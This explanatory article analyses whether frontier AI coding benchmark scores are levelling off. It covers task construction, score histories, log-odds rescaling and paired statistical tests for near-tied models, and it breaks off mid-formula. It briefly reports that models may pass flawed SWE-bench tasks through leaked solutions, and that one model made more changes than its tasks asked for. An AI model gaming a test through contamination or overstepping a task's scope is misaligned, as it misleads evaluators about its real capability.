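# Are coding benchmark scores of frontier AI models levelling off, and what do near-tied scores show?

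## How a coding benchmark produces a score, and what a plateau can mean

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading, which AI developers and outside researchers use to score and compare models. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model that solves 400 of them scores 80%. Suppose two leading models score 80% and 82%, and the best score a year earlier was 79%. These scores alone don't show that models have nearly stopped getting better at writing software, or that these two are about equally good at it, though either may be true. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) raised the same doubt about real scores. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from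 the tasks.

### From a bug report to a percentage

Each SWE-bench task is based on a problem that human programmers had already fixed. On GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code, a user who finds a fault writes an issue describing it. A programmer then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's repository (its whole body of code), and the maintainers merge the change if they approve it. The makers of SWE-bench looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also added or changed tests. They kept only those where the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing after the fix. *AIOS* (2024) reports that this process reduced about 90,000 pull requests from twelve Python repositories to 2,294.

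One of these tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the issue, which is about a bug in `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression. Given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, the function crashes because it tries to use a variable that has no value yet. The model receives this short report and the SymPy repository as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the tests that will grade its work or the gold patch, which is the human-written code change that originally solved the task.

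A language model on its own only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. The model outputs an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next action. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe one scaffold, SWE-Agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. SWE-bench's own comparison of models uses a much simpler scaffold that provides only a command line. A published score always depends on both the model and the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-Agent and 33.2% in another scaffold.

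In the SymPy task, a competent model would find `kernS` in the repository, work out why the variable is missing, and edit the code to produce a patch. A grading program applies the patch to the repository and runs hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass. In the SymPy task, the new test line checks that `kernS` turns the text that triggered the bug into the right expression. The remaining hidden tests are regression tests, which passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch has broken nothing else.

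The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test out of fifty scores zero, just as an empty patch does. Any patch that passes all the tests counts, because the grader does not compare it with the gold patch. Gold patches can be very small. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the problem is a needless database query when a username is missing, and the gold patch adds two lines that make the function stop early.

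The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the model resolves. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 if the patch for task *i* passes all its tests and *x*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. Over *n* tasks,

resolve rate = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead is a net difference of ten tasks. The leader may have solved ten tasks that its rival failed and matched it on the rest, or it may have solved sixty that the rival failed and failed fifty that the rival solved. The scores can be the same in both cases, but in the second case the two models have quite different strengths.

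There is a further complication. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can resolve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers therefore often report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If *p*ᵢ is that probability for task *i*,

pass@1 = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.

The *p*ᵢ can't be observed directly, so pass@1 has to be estimated from the resolve rate on one run through the benchmark or, better, from the average over several runs.

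### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of the original SWE-bench, released by OpenAI and the original authors in August 2024. Before the release, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers checking each one. A task was dropped if any of the three found a serious fault in the issue or its tests, and 68.3% of the sample were removed for faults of all kinds. The final 500 tasks still come from the original twelve Python repositories, and nearly half come from Django alone. According to Brand and Denain, 87% are bug fixes, and the developers judged that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Even a perfect score would therefore be evidence only about small, clearly described fixes in well-known Python projects, which are a small part of software engineering.

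*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The tasks may take a professional hours or days and often involve changes to several files. The public tasks come from 11 of the repositories, and *SWE-Replay* (2026) counts 731 of them, in several programming languages. The tasks from the other 30 repositories are not public, and 18 of those repositories contain the private code of start-up companies.

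Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks at a computer's command line, in software engineering and fields such as security and data science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script. The task set changes from version to version, so a score means little without its version number. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and Terminal-Bench 3.0 opened with 74 harder ones. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers repaired nineteen of those 74 and removed eight, leaving 66.

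FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, requires more than working code. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), open-source maintainers wrote 150 private tasks and the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. In one task, the model must send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The user would see identical output, but the patch failed a blocker. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a successor with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Because a FrontierCode score is not a resolve rate, 45% on FrontierCode is not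 directly comparable to 45% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Four claims inside the word "plateau"

People who say that coding scores have reached a plateau may mean any of four things. The best score may be rising more slowly than before. Several of the top models may score within a few points of one another. Scores may have reached the test's ceiling, the highest score that valid solutions can earn, which is below 100% if some tasks are flawed. Or the models' ability to write software may have stopped growing. The first three describe scores, while the last is a claim about ability, and any one of the four can be true while the others are false. The table gives an invented example of each, on a test with 100 tasks.

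| The only true claim | Best score two years ago | Best score last year | Best score this year | Runner-up this year | Ceiling | Ability over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best score rises more slowly | 30 | 60 | 70 | 55 | 100 | Grew |
| Top models cluster | 25 | 40 | 60 | 59 | 100 | Grew |
| The test has reached its ceiling | 40 | 60 | 90 | 72 | 90 | Grew |
| Ability has stopped growing | 40 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 100 | Did not grow |

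If models solve a benchmark's easy tasks first, we would expect the best score to rise more slowly over time even if the models improve steadily. For example, the best score might rise 30 points in one year through repairs that take a programmer ten minutes. Once those run out, it might rise only 10 points the next year, through jobs that take two days. The second gain may well require more new skill than the first, but the score gives every task the same weight.

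Competition alone can cause scores to cluster. For example, two companies with similar methods and computing power might release models in the same month that score 60 and 59. Both models could still be far better than anything available a year earlier, and the best score could be rising faster than ever.

In the ceiling case, ten of the hundred tasks have tests that reject correct code, so a model that doesn't cheat can score at most 90. One model rises from 60 to 90, 18 points ahead of the next-best model. The scores up to that point don't look like a plateau, but the best score can't rise any further, even if the models improve.

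The case of stalled ability is the hardest to recognize, because scores still rise. This year's leading model scored twelve points higher than last year's, but the whole gain came from tasks whose solutions were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. On tasks that were not in its training data, it does no better than last year's model. So neither a rising score nor a flat one is enough to show whether ability has grown.

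Real benchmarks seldom produce such clean cases. Late in a test's life, slow gains, clustered scores and a ceiling tend to appear together, because a leader at the ceiling cannot pull away and its rivals catch up. Seeing one of the three is therefore some reason to suspect the other two. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models are still improving, because scores at the ceiling would look the same either way.

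### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) names two of the combinations. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnated when the scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. The paper also reanalyses published leaderboards to build a numerical index of saturation.

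Saturation can be good news, because if the tasks are sound and the models can do nearly all of them, the models now have the skill the benchmark measures. Stagnation doesn't support that conclusion, since many tasks remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues list several possible causes of stagnation, including a real limit in current models, noise in the measurement, and a test too coarse to detect the differences that exist. They add that a stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again once a new kind of model arrives.

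"Stagnation" is a somewhat unfortunate word for this, because the definition compares the leading models' scores at one moment and doesn't measure how fast those scores are rising. The invented models at 60 and 59 would meet it even though the best score on their test had just risen by 20 points.

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) shows what stagnation might look like far below any plausible ceiling. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday office-style tasks, a broader field than coding, and found the best three within 1.1 points of one another, with the leader at 62.5%. Whether that counts as stagnation depends on how large a gap chance alone could produce and how many of the unsolved tasks are solvable. The number of solvable tasks is usually harder to find out. A score of 81% on SWE-bench Verified is near the ceiling if a sixth of the tasks are broken and far from it if none are, and it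 took expert audits to learn anything about how many are broken.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers also use benchmark scores to assess safety. In 2024 OpenAI made SWE-bench one of several tests in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for judging whether a model is becoming dangerous, as a measure of how far models could act on their own. If some tasks in such a test are impossible, they limit the score a model can reach and make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI created the Verified subset for this reason. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the subset. A somewhat easier mix of tasks may explain part of the difference, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. A safety team that assumed a flat score meant ability had stopped growing could miss the growth it was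 supposed to detect.

Near-ties are the greater danger for buyers. Akhtar and colleagues say benchmark scores increasingly shape decisions, including those about deployment and investment, and even a one-point lead puts one product above another on a leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra led ShellBench with 62.5%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at about one-sixth of the estimated cost per attempt. A firm for which each failure is expensive might reasonably pay for the leader if the 1.1-point gap is real, but if the gap is noise, the firm would be paying about six times as much per attempt for an advantage the test had not shown to exist.

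## Score histories: where progress slowed and where it did not

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed only briefly. In the six months to February 2026, the best published score rose just six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. It then reached 93.9% in April and 96.0% in July. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score more than tripled in eight months. Scores on some newer tests barely changed over the summer of 2026, while other tests of the same models showed large gains.

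### The two SWE-bench records

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces the SWE-bench record from 1.96% in October 2023 to 95.0% in June 2026. This record combines two tests, because the earliest scores come from the original 2,294 tasks and the later ones from the 500 in the Verified subset. The switch alone roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, but most of the increase still came on the Verified subset. Anthropic's models rose from 63.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 81.42% (Claude Opus 4.6), then well above that during 2026. Anthropic ran all the evaluations in this table.

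| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests published at release. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The June and July scores are averages over five runs. Anthropic explained at launch that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the half-point gap between the two models' scores doesn't indicate a difference in programming skill.

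The April jump looks less abrupt if we count only publicly available models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The best score among its public models rose from 81.42% to 87.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 88.6% with Opus 4.8, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which copies the table from that model's system card. Fable 5 then raised the best score for a public model to 95.0%. With or without Mythos Preview, the best score rose much faster after February than before it.

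Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose even more steeply. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5, and no independent run has scored as high. Michels and colleagues note that the best results from Scale AI, the company that makes the benchmark, are about 59% to 61%, though Scale had not yet tested the June models. With 60% as the end point, the rise is still about 37 points.

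The Pro record then stopped rising, with Opus 5 scoring about a point less in July than Mythos 5 had in June. One month is too short to call this a plateau. Scores may have little room left to rise, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### The plateau argument and what came after it

People who saw a plateau in early 2026 pointed to shrinking gains. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine Claude scores on SWE-bench Verified, of which the last five are 72.7%, 74.5%, 77.2%, 80.9% and 81.42%. Those five scores rose 8.72 points over nine months, less than the smallest single jump early in the series. The last gain, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, was 0.52 points, and Anthropic used a modified prompt for the Opus 4.6 score.

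CodeSOTA's *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified* noted that a Claude model had scored 97.8% on HumanEval, an older test of 164 short Python problems. It concluded that raw model capability was "plateauing" and that differences between systems now came from their scaffolds.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that progress on SWE-bench Verified "has slowed" and attributed much of the slowdown to the test itself. It had found flawed tasks that rejected correct code, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect models' exposure to the benchmark in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

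The plateau suggested by shrinking gains ended within about two months. In April, Mythos Preview scored 12.5 points more than Opus 4.6, a bigger gain than the last five models in Keenable's series had made together. Keenable checked its sources up to 28 August 2026, but its series stops at Opus 4.6 and leaves out the scores of 93.9%, 95.0% and 96.0% that Anthropic had published by then.

CodeSOTA uses HumanEval, where leading models have little room left to improve. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the benchmark in 2021, and by 2024 or 2025 the leading models had passed 95%. Michels and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to noise in the dataset, so a score of 97.8% is not evidence that ability has stopped growing. SWE-bench Verified had far more room for improvement, and scores there kept rising.

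The later jump is weaker evidence against OpenAI's argument, because leaked solutions could have produced some of the rise. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and judged 59.4% of them, about 82, to be flawed. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Opus 5 scored 96%, so it must have passed many of them, either fairly or by using information it should not have had.

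SWE-bench Verified alone can't show whether ability grew, but other tests give some reason to think it did. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch, yet scores there also rose. FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 harder command-line tasks released in mid-2026, also suggests that ability grew. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, ran it on three Claude models. Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and Opus 5 scored 43.3%. From Fable 5 to Opus 5, the score rose by 9.5 points on FrontierBench, by one point on SWE-bench Verified and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro.

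Differences in safeguards, rather than in skill, probably account for part of that 9.5-point gain. When Anthropic ran the same tasks, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 26% of its attempts and handed the work to Opus 4.8, while Opus 5's interrupted only 4%. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is harder to explain by safeguards, because handing work to Opus 4.8 cannot make Opus 5 look better than Opus 4.8.

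### What a percentage point is worth near the top

Percentage points can make steady improvement look like a slowdown. Of the 500 Verified tasks, a model that scores 74.9% fails about 125, one that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and one that scores 95.0% fails 25. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% removed 24% of the failures, and the rise from 80.9% to 95.0% removed 74% of those that were left.

A common way to put such gains on one scale is to use log-odds. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

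log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Scores of 74.9%, 80.9% and 95.0% correspond to log-odds of 1.09, 1.44 and 2.94. The second rise was 2.4 times the first in percentage points (14.1 against 6.0) and 4.3 times the first in log-odds (1.50 against 0.35).

The reason for using this scale is a simple model of how scores depend on ability. Suppose that every task on a test has the same difficulty *b*, and that a model with ability *a* succeeds with probability

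*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. Solving it for *a* − *b* gives the log-odds of *p*, so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds but not in points, as the table shows.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained from the row above | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 56% |
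| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 62% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 63% |

Ability grows by one unit in each row, but the gain in points falls from 23.1 to 1.1. A chart of these scores would look like a plateau even though the model improved at a constant rate.

The same thing may be happening in the latest scores. The best Verified score rose by 2.1 points, or 0.44 in log-odds, from Mythos Preview in April to Opus 5 in July. In the six months that OpenAI called slow, it rose by more points (6.0) but slightly less in log-odds (0.35).

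Whether SWE-Bench Pro or SWE-bench Verified shows more progress also depends on the scale. Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the score rose by 16.0 points on Pro and 7.9 on Verified, but in log-odds the gain was larger on Verified (1.10, compared with 0.82 on Pro). The smaller point gain on Verified is therefore not evidence that progress was slower there.

None of this proves that ability grew steadily. The formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability, that all tasks are equally hard, and that a good enough model could pass every one of them. Real benchmarks violate all three to some degree.

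When a test's tasks differ in difficulty, scores can rise more slowly in the middle of its history even if ability grows steadily. Suppose half the tasks on an invented test have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 6. As a model's ability rises from 0 to 6 in equal steps, its score goes 25%, 37%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 63%, 75%. Progress seems to slow as the model runs out of easy tasks and to speed up again once it can solve more of the hard ones. SWE-bench Verified scores slowed and then sped up in a similar way, at a higher level, so their history is compatible with either a sudden gain in ability or a fairly steady one.

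As models solve more of the sound tasks, flawed tasks make up a growing share of their remaining failures. Suppose that 15 of the 500 tasks, or 3%, have tests that no correct solution can pass. When a model scores 75%, those tasks account for 15 of its 125 failures, or 12%. When it scores 96%, they account for 15 of its 20 failures, or 75%. Counting them as failures of the model understates how close it is to the highest score that correct solutions can earn.

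The log-odds then become unreliable as well. If the ceiling were 97%, the adjusted log-odds would compare solved tasks with only the solvable tasks still unsolved. The rise from 93.9% to 96.0% would then be worth 1.15 instead of 0.44, so excluding fifteen unsolvable tasks would more than double the gain. Luck also matters more near the top, because one extra solved task adds about 0.05 to the log-odds at 96%, compared with about 0.01 at 75%. Rescaling is a good reason not to read a small gain near the top as a stall, but it can't precisely measure how much ability improved.

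### When the test changes

Terminal-Bench shows how a new version can interrupt a benchmark's score history. A chart that ignored the version numbers would show the best score at its 2025 level in July 2026 and at twice that level by September.

| Version | Tasks | Date | Leading result | Model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | – | May 2025 | 43.2% | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic |
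| 2.0 | 89 | June 2026 | 73.2% | GPT-5.5 | Vals AI |
| 2.1 | 89 | June 2026 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 2.1 | 89 | September 2026 | 89.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google |
| 3.0 | 74 | July 2026 | 43.3% | Claude Opus 5 | Harbor |
| 4.0 | 66 | September 2026 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 4.0 | 66 | September 2026 | 70.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic |

Terminal-Bench (2025) reported the first of these records and noted that 43.2% was the lowest score on Anthropic's model card, which made the test useful when scores on other tests were nearing the maximum. The 2.0 result is from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an independent leaderboard that Vals AI has since archived. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reports Google's figure for version 2.1, on which the top three models scored 89.4%, 89.1% and 88.8%.

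The 3.0 row is the FrontierBench result from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. FrontierBench v0.1 and Terminal-Bench 3.0 are almost certainly two names for one test. Both have 74 tasks from the same team, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't be joined by adding a single correction, because the three models tested on both gained different amounts. After the maintainers repaired or removed 27 tasks, Fable 5 gained 10.7 points, Opus 5 gained 9.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9. Different organisations ran the two sets of tests, so the repairs may not account for all of these gains.

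A change of scaffold can make older and newer scores hard to compare even when the tasks stay the same. Anthropic reported a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 74.6% for Opus 4.8 in that model's system card, then 82.7% for the same model and benchmark version in its next card. It had switched scaffolds in between because the old one ran out of time 2.7 times as often at one setting. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with the newer scaffold, which is 13.4 points above Opus 4.8's older score but 5.3 points above its score with the same scaffold.

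Independent evaluators face the same difficulty. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself with one scaffold for most models, which should give a cleaner trend than a mixture of developers' reports. According to its SWE-bench page, it upgraded the scaffold, computing environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It re-evaluated key models, and its default graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. Those results therefore begin in the same month that OpenAI said progress on the benchmark had slowed.

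Omitted tasks seem to matter less. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 omitted tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects a far smaller effect, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them.

### The autumn 2026 releases

By autumn the developers had largely moved to newer tests, and most scores on those rose. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 49.1% for that model on FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1. On the second version of FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering problems, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave GPT-6 Astra 59.1%. On another test, SWE-sweep, no model in Google DeepMind's table scored above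 Carbon's 9.6%, so the models are still far from the maximum score on that test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, has better evidence of a slowdown than anything in the SWE-bench record. It gives scores on several tests for three models released in June, July and September.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 (June) | Claude Opus 5 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 53.5% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
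| DeepSWE 1.1 | 69.9% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

The FrontierCode score did not change in three months and was far from 100%. The score on DeepSWE, which has 113 long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, rose by only 0.4 points between July and September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the same models gained 13.4 points over the whole period.

A general stall in coding ability would not easily explain the Terminal-Bench gain. The other two rows might reflect a stall in some particular skill, or features of the tests. On FrontierCode, for instance, Opus 5 scored worse at its highest effort settings, where a model does more reasoning before it finishes. Anthropic found that it was making more changes than the task asked for, which the grader penalised, and that a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. The flat score may therefore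 partly reflect habits that prompting can change. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a similar instruction and it still scored 53.3%.

The DeepSWE figures are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 68.8% on DeepSWE 1.1, while OpenAI's table lists the same model at 73.7%. That 4.9-point difference is more than ten times the 0.4-point gain from July to September.

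### Which scores developers choose to publish

The SWE-bench Verified record tapers off in mid-2026 mainly because developers stopped reporting scores. OpenAI stopped in February. Michels and colleagues note that most of the later points on their chart are Anthropic's, since few of its rivals still release a Verified score with a new model. By July, Anthropic had dropped the test from the summary table in its Opus 5 card and mentioned the 96.0% score only in the text. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 contain no scores from any version of SWE-bench. The public leaderboard had also accepted no submissions since 26 February 2026, according to Valletta Software's *Best LLM for Coding*.

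A chart of the best Verified score would therefore show a flat line from July onwards, but because of a lack of data. The same may happen with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that test after finding the broken tasks, less than a year after the best score was 23.3%.

Developers tend to drop a test once its scores are high and adopt one on which scores are still low. The tests in use at any moment therefore mostly have room for large gains, and the slow final stretch of each test goes unrecorded. As a result, someone who looks only at current launch tables will see steep progress more often than someone who follows every test to its end.

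Developers also have an incentive to report the tests on which their models do well. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 table includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Carbon has the highest score, and leaves out FrontierCode 2.0, where Carbon ranks fourth of five in Anthropic's table. Anthropic's table includes FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 comes first, and leaves out Terminal-Bench 4.0. This pattern is consistent with selective reporting but doesn't prove it, and each table also includes at least one test that a rival wins.

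Reporting only the best score across several settings can add a smaller bias. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives each model's highest score at any effort setting. Even if a model's true success rate is the same at five settings, its scores will vary by chance, and the highest will usually be a little above the true rate. Comparing that highest score with an older score from a single setting would exaggerate progress.

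## The statistics of a small gap between two models

In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench ran a group of current models on SWE-bench Verified, all in the same scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, found it odd that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 75.6%. The gap is six tasks out of 500. Before concluding that the older model is better, we need to know how far apart two equally good models would score by chance.

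*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out most of the method, which comes from the statistics of experiments. It treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a very large, imaginary pool of similar tasks. The score on the sample estimates the model's success rate over the whole pool, which is the quantity of interest.

### The error in one score

Suppose a model would succeed on a share *p* of the pool. Its result on one randomly drawn task is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is the square root of that:

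SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Nobody knows the true *p*, so researchers use the measured score instead. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to each side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 500 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

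The error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The same 80% score on a test of 66 tasks would have an interval of almost ±10 points.

### Two models on the same tasks

Now suppose that model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 390. If the errors in the two scores were independent, their variances would add up:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = 2.6 points.

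The interval for the gap would then be 2 ± 5 points, from −3 to +7. This calculation is right for two models tested on different tasks, but it overstates the uncertainty when they work on the same ones. A sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores, and that shared effect cancels when we subtract them.

A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the models task by task. Suppose the 500 results look like this:

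| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

The difference between the models is +1 on 30 tasks, −1 on 20 tasks and 0 on the other 450. If *a* is the share of tasks that only A solves and *b* the share that only B solves, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*).

With *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.04, this gives 1.4 points. The interval is 2 ± 2.8, from −0.8 to +4.8, which is much narrower than before but still includes zero.

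McNemar's test asks the same question as a matter of coin tosses. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be equally likely to favour A or B. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2.0.

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The exact probability that 50 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 is 0.20, so such a result is quite ordinary. To pass the exact test, the disagreements would have had to split at least 33 to 17, a gap of 3.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap (which repeatedly redraws the tasks at random from the existing ones) and this kind of test give practically the same answer.

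The same two-point gap can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often the models disagree.

| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.8 to +3.2 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 | −0.8 to +4.8 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 | −2.1 to +6.1 | 0.4 |
| 88 | 78 | 2.6 | −3.0 to +7.0 | 0.5 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated. A scores 80% and B scores 78% in every row, and their separate error bars overlap heavily in all four. Yet A's lead in the first row is almost certainly real, so overlapping error bars are weak evidence that a lead is due to chance.

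Wang offers a rule of thumb for comparing two models when nobody has published their results for each task. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests, including SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error of the gap was usually close to the standard error of a single score. For the two Claude models that would be about 1.9 points, so a lead of 1.2 points is well within the range of chance. The rule implies that two models scoring 80% typically disagree on about 16% of tasks. A and B disagree on only 10%, so they are easier to tell apart than most pairs.

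### How many tasks a two-point gap needs

A test may fail to find a real difference because it is too small. Statisticians call the chance of finding a difference that does exist the power of a test, and they usually aim for 80%. To be significant, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Writing *d* for the share of tasks on which the models disagree and *δ* for the true gap, and solving for the number of tasks, we get

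*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

If two models disagree on 10% of tasks (*d* = 0.10), detecting a two-point gap (*δ* = 0.02) would take about 1,950 tasks, nearly four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. Detecting a one-point gap at the same rate of disagreement would take about 7,800. If the models disagreed on 16% of tasks, as Wang's rule suggests, the two-point gap would take about 3,100.

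With 500 tasks and 10% disagreement, a single run has only about a 29% chance of detecting a true two-point gap, though it can reliably detect gaps of about four points. A measured gap must be at least 2.8 points to count as significant, so any run that detects a true two-point gap also overestimates its size.

In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Few of the coding benchmarks that developers now report have close to that many. Even the public part of SWE-Bench Pro falls short, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. Long tasks are expensive to write and run, which is a good reason to use fewer of them, but the resulting benchmarks can't reliably distinguish models that are close in ability.

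Wang argues that in an ordinary benchmark, hard tasks do not make up for having few tasks, even though nobody solves them by guessing. Once models solve some of the tasks some of the time, each task yields a single pass or fail, and the usual arithmetic applies however much work went into it. Wang makes an exception for a famous open problem, where one success would settle the matter.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot fix

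A model's score can miss the true rate for two reasons. The sample of tasks may be unusually easy or hard, and the model may be lucky or unlucky on the tasks it gets. If *p*ᵢ is again the model's chance of success on task *i*, and it makes *K* attempts at each task, then

SE² = [Var(*p*ᵢ) + mean(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *K*] / *n*.

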